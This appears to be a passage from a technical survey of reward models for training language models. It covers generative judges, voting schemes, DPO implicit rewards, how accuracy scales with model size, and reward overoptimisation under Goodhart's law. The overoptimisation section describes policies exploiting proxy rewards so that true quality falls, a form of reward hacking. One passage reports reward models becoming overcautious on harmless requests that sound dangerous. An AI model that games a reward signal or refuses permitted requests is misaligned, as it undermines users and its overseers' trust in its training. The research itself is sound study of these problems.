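When a language model sees two responses in one input, it often favours one because of its position. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for legal questions, has generative models judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and averages the two results. A model that always picks the first response is right in one of the two orders, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. With a single order, its accuracy would depend on how often the better response came first. When using the verdicts to train a policy, Raychev and colleagues add the two together and discard the pair if they cancel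 out.

### Marks and votes

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, and a verdict like "A is better" isn't a number. One solution is to compare each response with a reference response and use the probability of the winning letter as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RRC* that this works poorly for thinking models because, once their analysis favors A, the probability of the letter "A" is often close to 1, whether A is slightly or far better.

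DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives marks instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe how it produces a judgement:

1. The model takes in a prompt and any number of responses.
2. It writes a list of principles for judging responses to this particular prompt.
3. It writes a critique of the responses based on those principles.
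4. It gives each response a whole-number mark from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

The researchers first collected judgements from existing models, then removed the incorrect ones and any prompts so easy that every judgement was correct. They fine-tuned the model on the rest, then trained it with reinforcement learning. A judgement earned +1 if it gave the best response a higher mark than every other response, and −1 otherwise.

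The principles seem to help. Before any of this training, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1% on RewardBench's tricky chat questions. Having it write its own principles before judging raised this to 64.0%, and using principles that had led to correct verdicts raised it to 68.0%. The researchers needed the right answers to select those principles, so the last figure indicates how much good principles could help, not what a model can achieve unaided. In the trained model, leaving out the principles lowered the average score over four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

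Marks from 1 to 10 are coarse, so two good responses often tie. DeepSeek-GRM can write several judgements with the responses in shuffled order and add up the marks. Suppose four judgements give one response 7, 8, 7 and 8, and another 7, 7, 8 and 7. On the first judgement alone, they tie, but the totals are 30 and 29. A scalar reward model can't improve in this way because it gives a response the same score every time.

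The 27-billion-parameter model averaged 67.9 over the benchmarks with one randomly sampled judgement, 70.6 with a vote over eight and 71.0 with a vote over 32. Some of this gain only makes up for the points lost by sampling randomly, which voting requires. A single judgement made by always choosing the most likely token scored 69.9, 1.1 points below the 32-vote result. On RewardBench, the model with 32 votes scored about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version with one judgement.

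Voting can only help when the judgements differ. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a generative reward model with 26 billion parameters that scores each of two responses and ranks them. In 78% of the groups of judgements sampled during its training, every judgement favoured the same response. More votes would rarely change the result in such cases, even if it was wrong.

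Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters to filter the votes by scoring how likely each written judgement is to be correct. Adding up only the half of 32 judgements that it scored highest raised the average to 72.8, the best result in the paper. Voting helped little in CLoud, a different combination in which the model writes a critique and then uses a scalar head to score the response. Eight votes raised its average only from 68.5 to 68.8, because the scores barely changed even when the critiques did.

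Writing a long analysis of every pair is wasteful if many pairs are easy. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model give five quick answers first. If at least four agree, the model outputs that answer. Otherwise it writes several longer analyses, and a small scoring network picks the best one. The scoring network learns from quality ratings between 0 and 1. Its loss has one term for matching the ratings and another for ranking better analyses above worse ones.

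On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the quick answers were enough for 58% of the questions. Accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 75.2% when the model always wrote a long analysis. The average time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, a reduction of about 35%, although the paper's text gives 62%. Replacing the scoring network with a majority vote lowered accuracy to 72.8%.

Math problems have definite answers, so these results may not carry over to human preferences. Agreement between quick answers shows that the model is consistent, but a biased model can be consistent too. If a model always favours the longer response, all five quick answers will agree and the longer analysis will never run.

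### Turning rankings into rewards

Wang and colleagues derive rewards from the generative reward model's verdicts rather than from marks or verdict probabilities. In the simpler version of their method, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, the reward model compares all 28 pairs, and each response earns 0.1 per win. To reduce noise, the model can judge each pair eight times and take the majority verdict, for a total of 224 judgements per prompt. The researchers randomly assign the two responses in each pair to positions A and B.

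Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. Suppose A beats B by seven votes to one, B beats C by six to two, and C beats A by five to three. Each response then has one win, so all three get the same reward. The researchers resolve such cycles by finding the order that goes against the fewest votes. Here that order is A, B, C, which goes against eight votes, while every other order goes against at least ten. A then gets two wins, B one and C none.

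The researchers' claim that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another is only partly true. If the verdicts contain no cycles, eight responses always earn 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, whether the best one is much better than the others or only slightly better. The group method of reinforcement learning used here then subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which doesn't restore the lost information about the size of the gaps.

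A second version of the method can preserve more information about the size of quality differences. It compares each response with a fixed set of *anchors*, which are responses that a reference policy wrote in advance. Two responses of similar quality will beat about the same number of anchors, while two of very different quality may have several anchors between them. The paper presents anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but eight responses and eight anchors require 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair of responses requires 28. Eight anchors reduce the number only for larger groups. For 64 responses, they require 512 comparisons instead of 2,016.

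Win counts and anchors both produced better policies than verdict probabilities did. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which a language model picks the winner, the win rate was 35.8% with verdict probabilities, 38.7% with win counts and 39.4% with anchors. All three results used the same 8-billion-parameter generative reward model and policies that reason before answering.

### The reward implied by a trained policy

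Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the relationship behind POLAR, that any reward can be written as a log ratio between two policies plus a constant for each prompt. DPO uses this ratio as the reward:

r(response) = β × log( p_trained(response) / p_reference(response) )

The reference is normally a copy of the policy from before training. The constant cancels when this reward goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, because both responses answer the same prompt. Training on the usual loss then changes the policy directly, making preferred responses more likely relative to the reference and rejected ones less likely.

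After training, anyone who can compute both models' probabilities can use their ratio to score new responses. Suppose β is 0.1 and a response has a log probability of −180 under the trained policy and −190 under the reference. Its implicit reward is 0.1 × 10, or 1.0. Another response has log probabilities of −175 and −173, so its reward is −0.2. The trained policy is more likely to write the second response, but the first response's implicit reward is 1.2 higher, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 0.77 probability that the first is preferred.

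Razin and colleagues proved that a policy's implicit reward can judge responses accurately even if the policy can't write good ones itself. They tested this on a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check: finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a scalar reward model, yet the same model never produced a valid route. This is possible because the reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. If the probability rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁸, the reward is positive, but the policy will still practically never write that response.

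The main weakness of the implicit reward is that it is sensitive to wording. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, using words such as "yes" and "sure", over replies that used "no" and "never". They then tested the models on replies such as "absolutely" and "nope". Scalar reward models chose correctly every time, but implicit rewards did so only about 2% of the time. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so making "sure" more likely can make "absolutely" less likely, even though the words mean the same thing.

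The effect was smaller on realistic data. The researchers trained scalar and implicit reward models from the same six chat models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. They trained on either UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset labeled by a language model, or RewardMATH, a set of math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
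| UltraFeedback | Similar responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Similar responses | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Math from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), an earlier study of models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, concluded that the implicit reward was consistently worse. The newer results contain one clear exception, in which the implicit reward was ten points better on math and code after training on general chat. Razin and colleagues did not establish why. For predicting preferences on prompts like those in the training data, the scalar head is the safer choice. The implicit reward is mainly useful when a developer already has a DPO-trained policy and wants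 rough scores without training another model.

### How the designs compare

Many published comparisons of reward model designs use models that also differ in size or training data. Liu and colleagues came closest to a fair test of scalar and generative reward models. They started every model from Gemma 2 27B, used the same settings, and trained each design on all the data it could accept.

| Design | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
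|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique, then scalar head (CLoud) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Scalar, comparing two responses | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered votes | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

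With one judgement each, the generative model leads the ordinary scalar model by only 1.3 points on average, but the gap varies widely between benchmarks. The generative model is 11 points better on RMB, a benchmark of everyday tasks, and seven points worse on PPE Correctness, which uses questions with checkable answers. PPE Preference is the most relevant benchmark for predicting human preferences, because its labels record which of two anonymous chatbots people preferred. The ordinary scalar model came first on it, ahead even of the generative model with 32 filtered votes.

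Wang and colleagues reached a different result with smaller models. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the same preference labels, and the generative one was clearly better at ranking responses on two benchmarks. However, it had also learned from the annotators' written explanations of their choices, which the scalar model couldn't use. Being able to use explanations is an advantage of the generative design when they exist, but it means that the two models didn't learn from the same information.

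The benchmark tables of Xue and colleagues compare models of different sizes trained on different data. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 79.2 on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore style, while the best scalar model in the table scored 70.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their own 7-billion-parameter version also scored 70.1, so the lead disappears at roughly equal size. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* points out that RM-Bench scores from models that compare two responses directly are not comparable with those from scalar models.

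*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a more recent comparison of 24 reward models. For each task, it has four responses in different styles and prompts that each make one of the four the right choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a talk for teenagers calls for a casual one. The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the right response in 69.97% of pairs. A generative model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four responses together got 69.77%. The scalar model had specialised training for the task, so the near tie doesn't isolate the effect of output form. The benchmark also tests whether a reward model follows a stated preference, which is easier to define than an unstated one.

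In one part of RMGAP, Zhou and Li used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, as a reward model in several ways without further training. Its accuracy varied by 23 points depending on how they read out its judgement. It got 66.8% of pairs right when the reward was the probability of a particular token, 58.2% when it ranked all four responses in words, and 43.8% when it gave each response a separate written score. The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the benchmark counts ties as errors and written scores often tie.

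The benchmark also measures consistency by rewording each prompt twice and checking whether the model still ranks all four responses in the same order. The best scalar model kept the same order in 58% of cases, but the 235-billion-parameter generative model did so in only 16%. Two reward models with almost the same pairwise accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their rankings depend on the wording of the prompt.

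## How much does accuracy improve with size?

### The first measurements

For their 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven scalar reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size and about 1.1 with each doubling of the data. The model sizes span a little over six doublings and the data three, so accuracy rose by roughly 11 points over the full range of sizes and roughly three over the full range of data.

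Size also helped on material unlike the training data. The reward models were trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, but the researchers also tested two of them on summaries of news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers on 62.4% of pairs and the 6.7-billion-parameter model on 66.5%, while two labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, and the smaller model scored the original above the altered version in 92.9% of cases and the larger one in 97.2%. But even the larger model did poorly when labellers had improved a summary by shortening it. It scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred that version 76.4% of the time.

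Two years later, researchers at Anthropic found a much weaker effect of size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on conversations between crowdworkers and an AI assistant. For the comparisons about helpfulness, this formula roughly fitted the results:

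accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but machine learning papers usually use the natural logarithm, for which log 2 is 0.693. If this one does, doubling the size adds 0.007 × 0.693, or about half a percentage point, and doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about one point. With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives an accuracy of 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest, which is 4,000 times bigger. Logarithms to base 10 would make both effects less than half as large, but doubling the data would still add about twice as much as doubling the size.

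### Why the two fits disagree

In the summarisation project, doubling the model's size improved accuracy as much as tripling the data. Data matters more in the formula from Bai and colleagues, where doubling it improves accuracy as much as making the model more than four times bigger.

When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on the summarisation data, the results no longer followed a simple trend. They changed fairly sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and the researchers suspected a link with the 6-billion-parameter model that had written the summaries. Since the same team found a smooth trend on its own data, the difference between the two teams' results probably comes from the comparisons rather than from how the teams trained their models.

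The seven models in the summarisation project had 160 million to 13 billion parameters, almost exactly the range in which the break occurs. The figure of 1.8 points per doubling may therefore average a large jump with smaller gains on either side of it, and it is a poor guide to how much accuracy improves between 13 billion and 26 billion parameters.

There are other plausible reasons, which neither team tested. Summarising Reddit posts is a single task, so a few thousand comparisons may teach a model most of what it needs to learn, leaving reading comprehension, which improves with size. Conversations can be about anything, so new comparisons keep adding new material. The conversation labels were also noisier, and more data helps to average out noise. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% between researchers and labellers in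 the summarisation project.

Larger reward models also seem to learn two different standards with less interference between them, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't show. Anthropic's data contained more comparisons about helpfulness than harmlessness, so the researchers tried giving the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the loss. Increasing the weight tenfold raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but by only 1.5% for the largest.

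### A limit at 65%?

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI trained reward models for its chatbot on 221,866 comparisons (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024, *ChatGLM-RLHF*). The 6-billion-parameter model matched people's choices on 59% of test pairs, and the 32-billion-parameter model on 65%. The researchers noted that Meta had reported about the same accuracy as the larger model's for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model, and suggested that the benefits of scaling have a limit.

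ChatGLM's own results don't support that conclusion very well. Accuracy rose six points over 2.4 doublings in model size, or 2.5 points per doubling, which is more than in the summarisation project. The apparent limit comes from the comparison with Llama 2, whose reward models scored about 61%, 61% and 64% at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but on a different test set with different labellers. The ChatGLM test pairs also came from a human evaluation with only 400 prompts. If there was one pair per prompt, the six-point gain amounts to 24 pairs.

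These early studies also report a single accuracy figure for very different judgements, although size may help more with some than with others. In one example from Anthropic's tests, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response the assistant admits that it doesn't know, and in the other it fluently explains that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of them. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. A bigger model's accuracy on this pair would depend on whether it has learned the number of electors, but choosing between two poems may not depend on any such fact.

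### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separated these kinds of judgement in a much larger experiment at Alibaba. As in Anthropic's preference model pretraining, the comparisons came from votes on internet forums. The researchers first trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. Stack Exchange gave the best results, with 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted chatbot users' votes about as well as one trained on the whole site.

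The researchers then collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. The two answers in each pair respond to the same question but have different net votes, with one extra vote given to an answer the questioner accepted. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, going through the data once. Throughout training, they measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources, which they divided into three groups.

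*Adversarial* tests contain responses that look good but have a hidden flaw, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written answer to a different question. The loss on all three test sets fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the training data cut the loss by roughly the same percentage. Dou and colleagues found the same kind of curve for POLAR, but for recognising authorship rather than judging quality.

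*Objective* tests have answers that a program or an answer key can check, in areas such as coding, mathematics, science and following exact instructions. Here the results depended on size:

- The 1.5-billion model did not improve on any of the six test sets.
- The 7-billion model improved slightly on a basic coding test and on instruction following, but got worse on harder tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
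- The 72-billion model improved on all six.

Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only above a certain size. They tested no models between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually.

*Subjective* tests record preferences. The researchers used votes by chatbot users from PPE Preference, ratings by trained annotators from HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness from RMB. More training data did not lower the loss at any model size, and on some of the tests the loss rose. The 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models were about equally good, but the smallest model differed clearly from both.

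A reward model's loss can rise even if it doesn't pick the wrong response more often. Suppose two models each agree with 70% of the labels. One always scores the response it picks 0.85 higher than the other response, which corresponds to a probability of 70%, and its average loss is 0.61. The other model always scores its pick 3 higher, which corresponds to 95%, and its average loss is 0.95, worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing. So if training on forum votes makes a model more confident, its loss can rise on labels that are hard to predict, even if its choices stay the same.

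Safety didn't fit the pattern either. The models became good at recognising responses to harmful requests, then stopped improving. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game, the loss rose late in training, which suggests that the models had become too cautious.

### Separating style from content

Wang and colleagues suspected that the effects of style obscured an improvement on the subjective tests. People and AI judges often prefer longer responses with more formatting. If a reward model gives less weight to length as it improves, it will disagree more often with labellers who still favour longer responses.

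To test this, the researchers measured four features of each response: its length in tokens and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature, they calculated a relative difference between the two responses,

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

so that responses of 300 and 200 tokens differ by 100/500, or 0.2. After normalising these differences, they combined them with the reward model's scores:

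combined score = α × (difference in reward) + β × (differences in style)

They fitted α and the four weights in β to the test labels. This "style control" adds the labellers' taste for long answers to every reward model's scores, so that no model is penalized for lacking it. The name is a little misleading, because it suggests that the method removes that taste. Fitting α also corrects for overconfidence, since it can shrink all the score differences at once.

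With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the chatbot users' votes, and the gap between results with and without style control grew with model size and training. Style control changed the HelpSteer2 results very little, perhaps because the annotators followed detailed guidelines. With style control, more training data still didn't clearly improve results on any of the subjective tests, and the researchers leave that as an open question.

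During training, the model first learns to rely on length and then partly unlearns this. Forum users prefer the longer answer more often than not. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy then slowly rose on the pairs won by the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. The models' choices always followed length more closely than the voters' choices did, but less so as the models got bigger and saw more data.

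### The same data at 7 and 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues meant training on forum votes to be only a first stage. They also fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, both with and without the forum training. Comparing the models without forum training shows the effect of size directly, because they come from one family and learned from the same comparisons. The table shows their accuracy after training on the largest dataset, about 800,000 pairs from a project called RLHFlow. The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

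| Test | 7B | 72B | Gain | Gain without style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' votes (PPE Preference) | 66.2 | 68.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4's view of helpfulness (RMB) | 78.7 | 79.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 76.6 | 87.8 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Maths (PPE) | 79.0 | 79.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Academic knowledge (PPE, MMLU-Pro) | 68.0 | 79.0 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| Graduate-level science (PPE, GPQA) | 57.3 | 62.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
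| Code (RM-Bench) | 65.4 | 72.2 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Inserted factual errors (RM-Bench) | 82.2 | 85.7 | 3.5 | 20.2 |

Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters is 3.4 doublings. Each doubling therefore raised accuracy on the votes of chatbot users by about 0.6 points, close to the half point in the formula from Bai and colleagues. On RM-Bench's maths questions, each doubling added more than three points.

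The maths result needs some caution because the larger model gained almost nothing on PPE's maths test, which uses problems from the same collection. The RM-Bench gain also shrinks to about two points after training on HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback, which are smaller datasets. Academic knowledge is a more reliable example, with the larger model ahead by 6.7 points after training on HelpSteer2, 6.8 after UltraFeedback and 11.1 after RLHFlow. This makes sense because larger language models contain more knowledge, and a reward model has little else to use when judging answers to a history question.

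The last row shows that style control can hide the benefit of a larger model. Without style control, the 7-billion-parameter model detected inserted errors only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the 72-billion-parameter model detected them 77% of the time. With style control, the smaller model's accuracy rises to 82%. The fitted weights can exploit any link between style and correctness in the test set, but a reward model in ordinary use doesn't include them. The 20-point gain without style control is therefore probably the more realistic measure of how much size helps in catching errors in fluent text.

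Some abilities didn't improve with size at all. On RMB's harmlessness test, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 60.5%.

### Forum votes as a starting point

Training on forum votes first usually raised accuracy after fine-tuning, especially when there were few human comparisons. The table gives results for the 72-billion-parameter model, with style control.

| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot users' votes, without and with forum training | Code, without and with forum training |
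|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 60.8 → 69.3 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 65.1 → 66.9 | 67.3 → 70.2 |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 68.1 → 68.9 | 72.2 → 73.5 |

The paper gives these improvements as relative changes, so its "14%" for code is the 8.6-point rise in the first row. The smaller model gained less on the chatbot users' votes, between 0.6 and 1.6 points. With 800,000 pairs, some scores fell slightly, including the 72-billion-parameter model's on RM-Bench maths, from 87.8% to 86.2%. Alibaba also used the forum-trained model in its own reinforcement learning, where it improved the policy on all the company's in-house benchmarks.

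The forum stage helped the 72-billion-parameter model less as the amount of human data grew. On the chatbot users' votes, the gain fell from 1.9 points with 7,000 comparisons to 0.8 with 800,000, and on code it fell from 8.6 points to 1.3. The forum stage is therefore most useful to developers who have only a few thousand comparisons of their own.

### Why human-preference accuracy barely rises

Making a reward model ten times larger adds about two points of accuracy on chatbot users' votes and up to 11 on questions with checkable answers. Style, noisy labels and real disagreement between people could each explain part of the difference.

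Style is the easiest explanation to test, and it explains less than Wang and colleagues hoped. It seems to explain some of the flat results during forum training, because the 72-billion-parameter model's advantage appears once the researchers control for style. But after fine-tuning on ordinary preference data, the gain from size is 2.0 points with style control and 2.1 without. Those models had already learned from their training data how much labellers like long answers.

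Some labels are noisy. In one pair from PPE Preference, a user asks for a response that proves or disproves that if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. The statement is false because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The voter preferred a response that claimed to prove it over one that gave this counterexample. WorldPM scored the correct response 2.6 points higher, which the test counted as a mistake.

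How much this matters depends on how many labels are wrong. If a share e of them is flipped at random, a model that is right with probability *a* has a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e) × *a*

so the highest possible score is 1 − e. Suppose that the ceiling is 70%. The measured accuracies of 66.2% and 68.1% then correspond to true accuracies of 90% and 95%. The larger model would have halved the error rate, just as it did on RM-Bench maths, and the flat results would be an illusion. If the ceiling is 80%, the true accuracies are 77% and 80%, and size really does help much less with preferences than with maths.

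Nobody knows which ceiling is right for PPE Preference. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) cites agreement rates of 70% to 80% for human preference labels, a range that includes both possible ceilings. It also tested seven reward models on subjective everyday requests. Their scores ranged from 59% to 84% on RewardBench 2 but only from 60% to 69% on the everyday requests, as expected if all seven were close to a ceiling. The paper concludes that people's tastes split roughly 70 to 30, but random mistakes by labellers could produce the same scores.

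Collecting several votes per pair would help settle the question. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, five designers judged each pair. A single designer agreed with the panel's majority, which includes that designer's own vote, about 74% of the time. *TASTE* recommends reporting accuracy separately for pairs on which the panel was nearly unanimous and pairs on which it split three to two. If larger reward models improved on the first group but not the second, the ceiling would be the cause. This check isn't possible on PPE Preference, which has only one vote per pair.

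Results on creative writing suggest that a low ceiling doesn't fully explain why scalar reward models score poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced 1,800 pairs of stories, poems and other texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed factual errors, bad grammar and large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators agreed on the better text. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. But a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters that reasons before judging reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so the labels contained a pattern that the scalar models largely missed.

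Larger models were not consistently more accurate. On the Chinese pairs, a scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 51.2%, while one with 8 billion from the same developer scored 52.0%. (Their English scores are less useful because the larger model's results are almost identical to those listed for an unrelated maths reward model, which looks like a copying error.) Among the generative models, a version with 14 billion parameters scored six points higher in English and 12 points higher in Chinese than the 7-billion version of the same model. But the 7-billion model that scored 81.8%, which was built on a different base model, beat both, so size was not the main factor there either.

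Wang and colleagues argue that conflicting votes mostly reflect real preferences rather than noise, but their experiment can't distinguish the two. They scored the forum pairs with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model, then trained new models only on the pairs where its scores contradicted the votes. The new models learned the opposite of the usual preferences and scored about 38% on PPE Preference, where guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the models would have learned nothing if those votes had been random. But selecting only the votes that contradict a reward model produces a dataset that consistently contradicts it, even if every vote was random.

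Tests of how well a model predicts one particular person's preferences give better evidence about real disagreement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this in three subject areas. The 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2's reward model beat the 1.8-billion version by 13 to 19 points, but the 20-billion version did worse than the 7-billion one in all three areas. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed no consistent trend with size. These models had learned to predict what people in general prefer, and getting better at that doesn't give a model any information about the particular user.

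When the reward model does get that information, size seems to help again. *PersRM-R1* (2025) gives generative reward models examples of one person's writing and asks them to judge which of two new texts that person would prefer. Larger models were consistently more accurate. On kinds of writing absent from its training data, the paper's own model reached 89.7% with 3 billion parameters and 92.3% with 7 billion. Predicting a writer's style is easier than predicting a chatbot user's vote, but the result suggests that reward models are limited partly by missing information about whose preferences they are predicting, which extra parameters can't provide.

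## Does a larger reward model resist overoptimisation?

Researchers usually measure pairwise accuracy on ordinary responses, but optimisation selects unusual ones. If a policy writes 1,000 responses to a prompt and the reward model selects one, a single bad response with an inflated score can be the one selected. A larger reward model could therefore be worth using even if it agrees with people only slightly more often. The main evidence comes from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues with gold and proxy reward models, in which larger proxies gave better results and allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

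### The 2022 experiments

The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for the gold model. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies, but left them out because they did little better than guessing. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the human-written demonstrations from InstructGPT. The researchers optimised it with best-of-N sampling and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

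They then put the scores on a common scale, where the starting policy's responses average zero and the gold scores have a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

One prompt in the experiments is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy and ten samples, best-of-N chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. With 100 samples it chose a muddled description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. Results for single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the gold score rose back to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, both scores change smoothly with the number of samples. The proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score peaks and then falls.

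### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found a formula for the gold reward R under each method. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The researchers found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

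The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d at the peak = α / 2β

KL at the peak = α² / 4β²

gold reward at the peak = α² / 4β

A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, and therefore

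d at the peak = e^(α/β − 1)

gold reward at the peak = β × e^(α/β − 1)

Suppose, only for illustration, that α is 0.6 and a larger proxy lowers β from 0.15 to 0.10. The table shows the gold reward from best-of-N at four distances, with the number of samples, N, calculated from KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N.

| Samples per prompt | KL (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.15 | Gold reward, β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
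| 6 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The smaller proxy peaks at 4 nats with a reward of 0.6, and the larger one at 9 nats with a reward of 0.9. Reaching the higher peak takes 150 times as many samples (22,000 rather than 147), but most of the benefit needs no extra sampling, because the larger proxy already gives a reward of 0.8 at 147 samples. The smaller proxy gives no more reward with 22,000 samples than with six.

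In reinforcement learning the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a similar change in β has a larger effect. When α is 0.6, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from 7.4 to 55 nats and raises the reward there from 0.82 to 1.48.

In the experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size under best-of-N. Under reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy and only β changed, so larger proxies had little advantage at first but a growing one with further optimisation. The trends were roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in parameters lowering β by about the same amount. They can't continue forever, because at some size β would reach zero, and the formula would then imply that no amount of optimisation could do harm.

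### Why the gold reward falls

Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues interpreted α and β using Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from random error. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. A response's expected gold score is then

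proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

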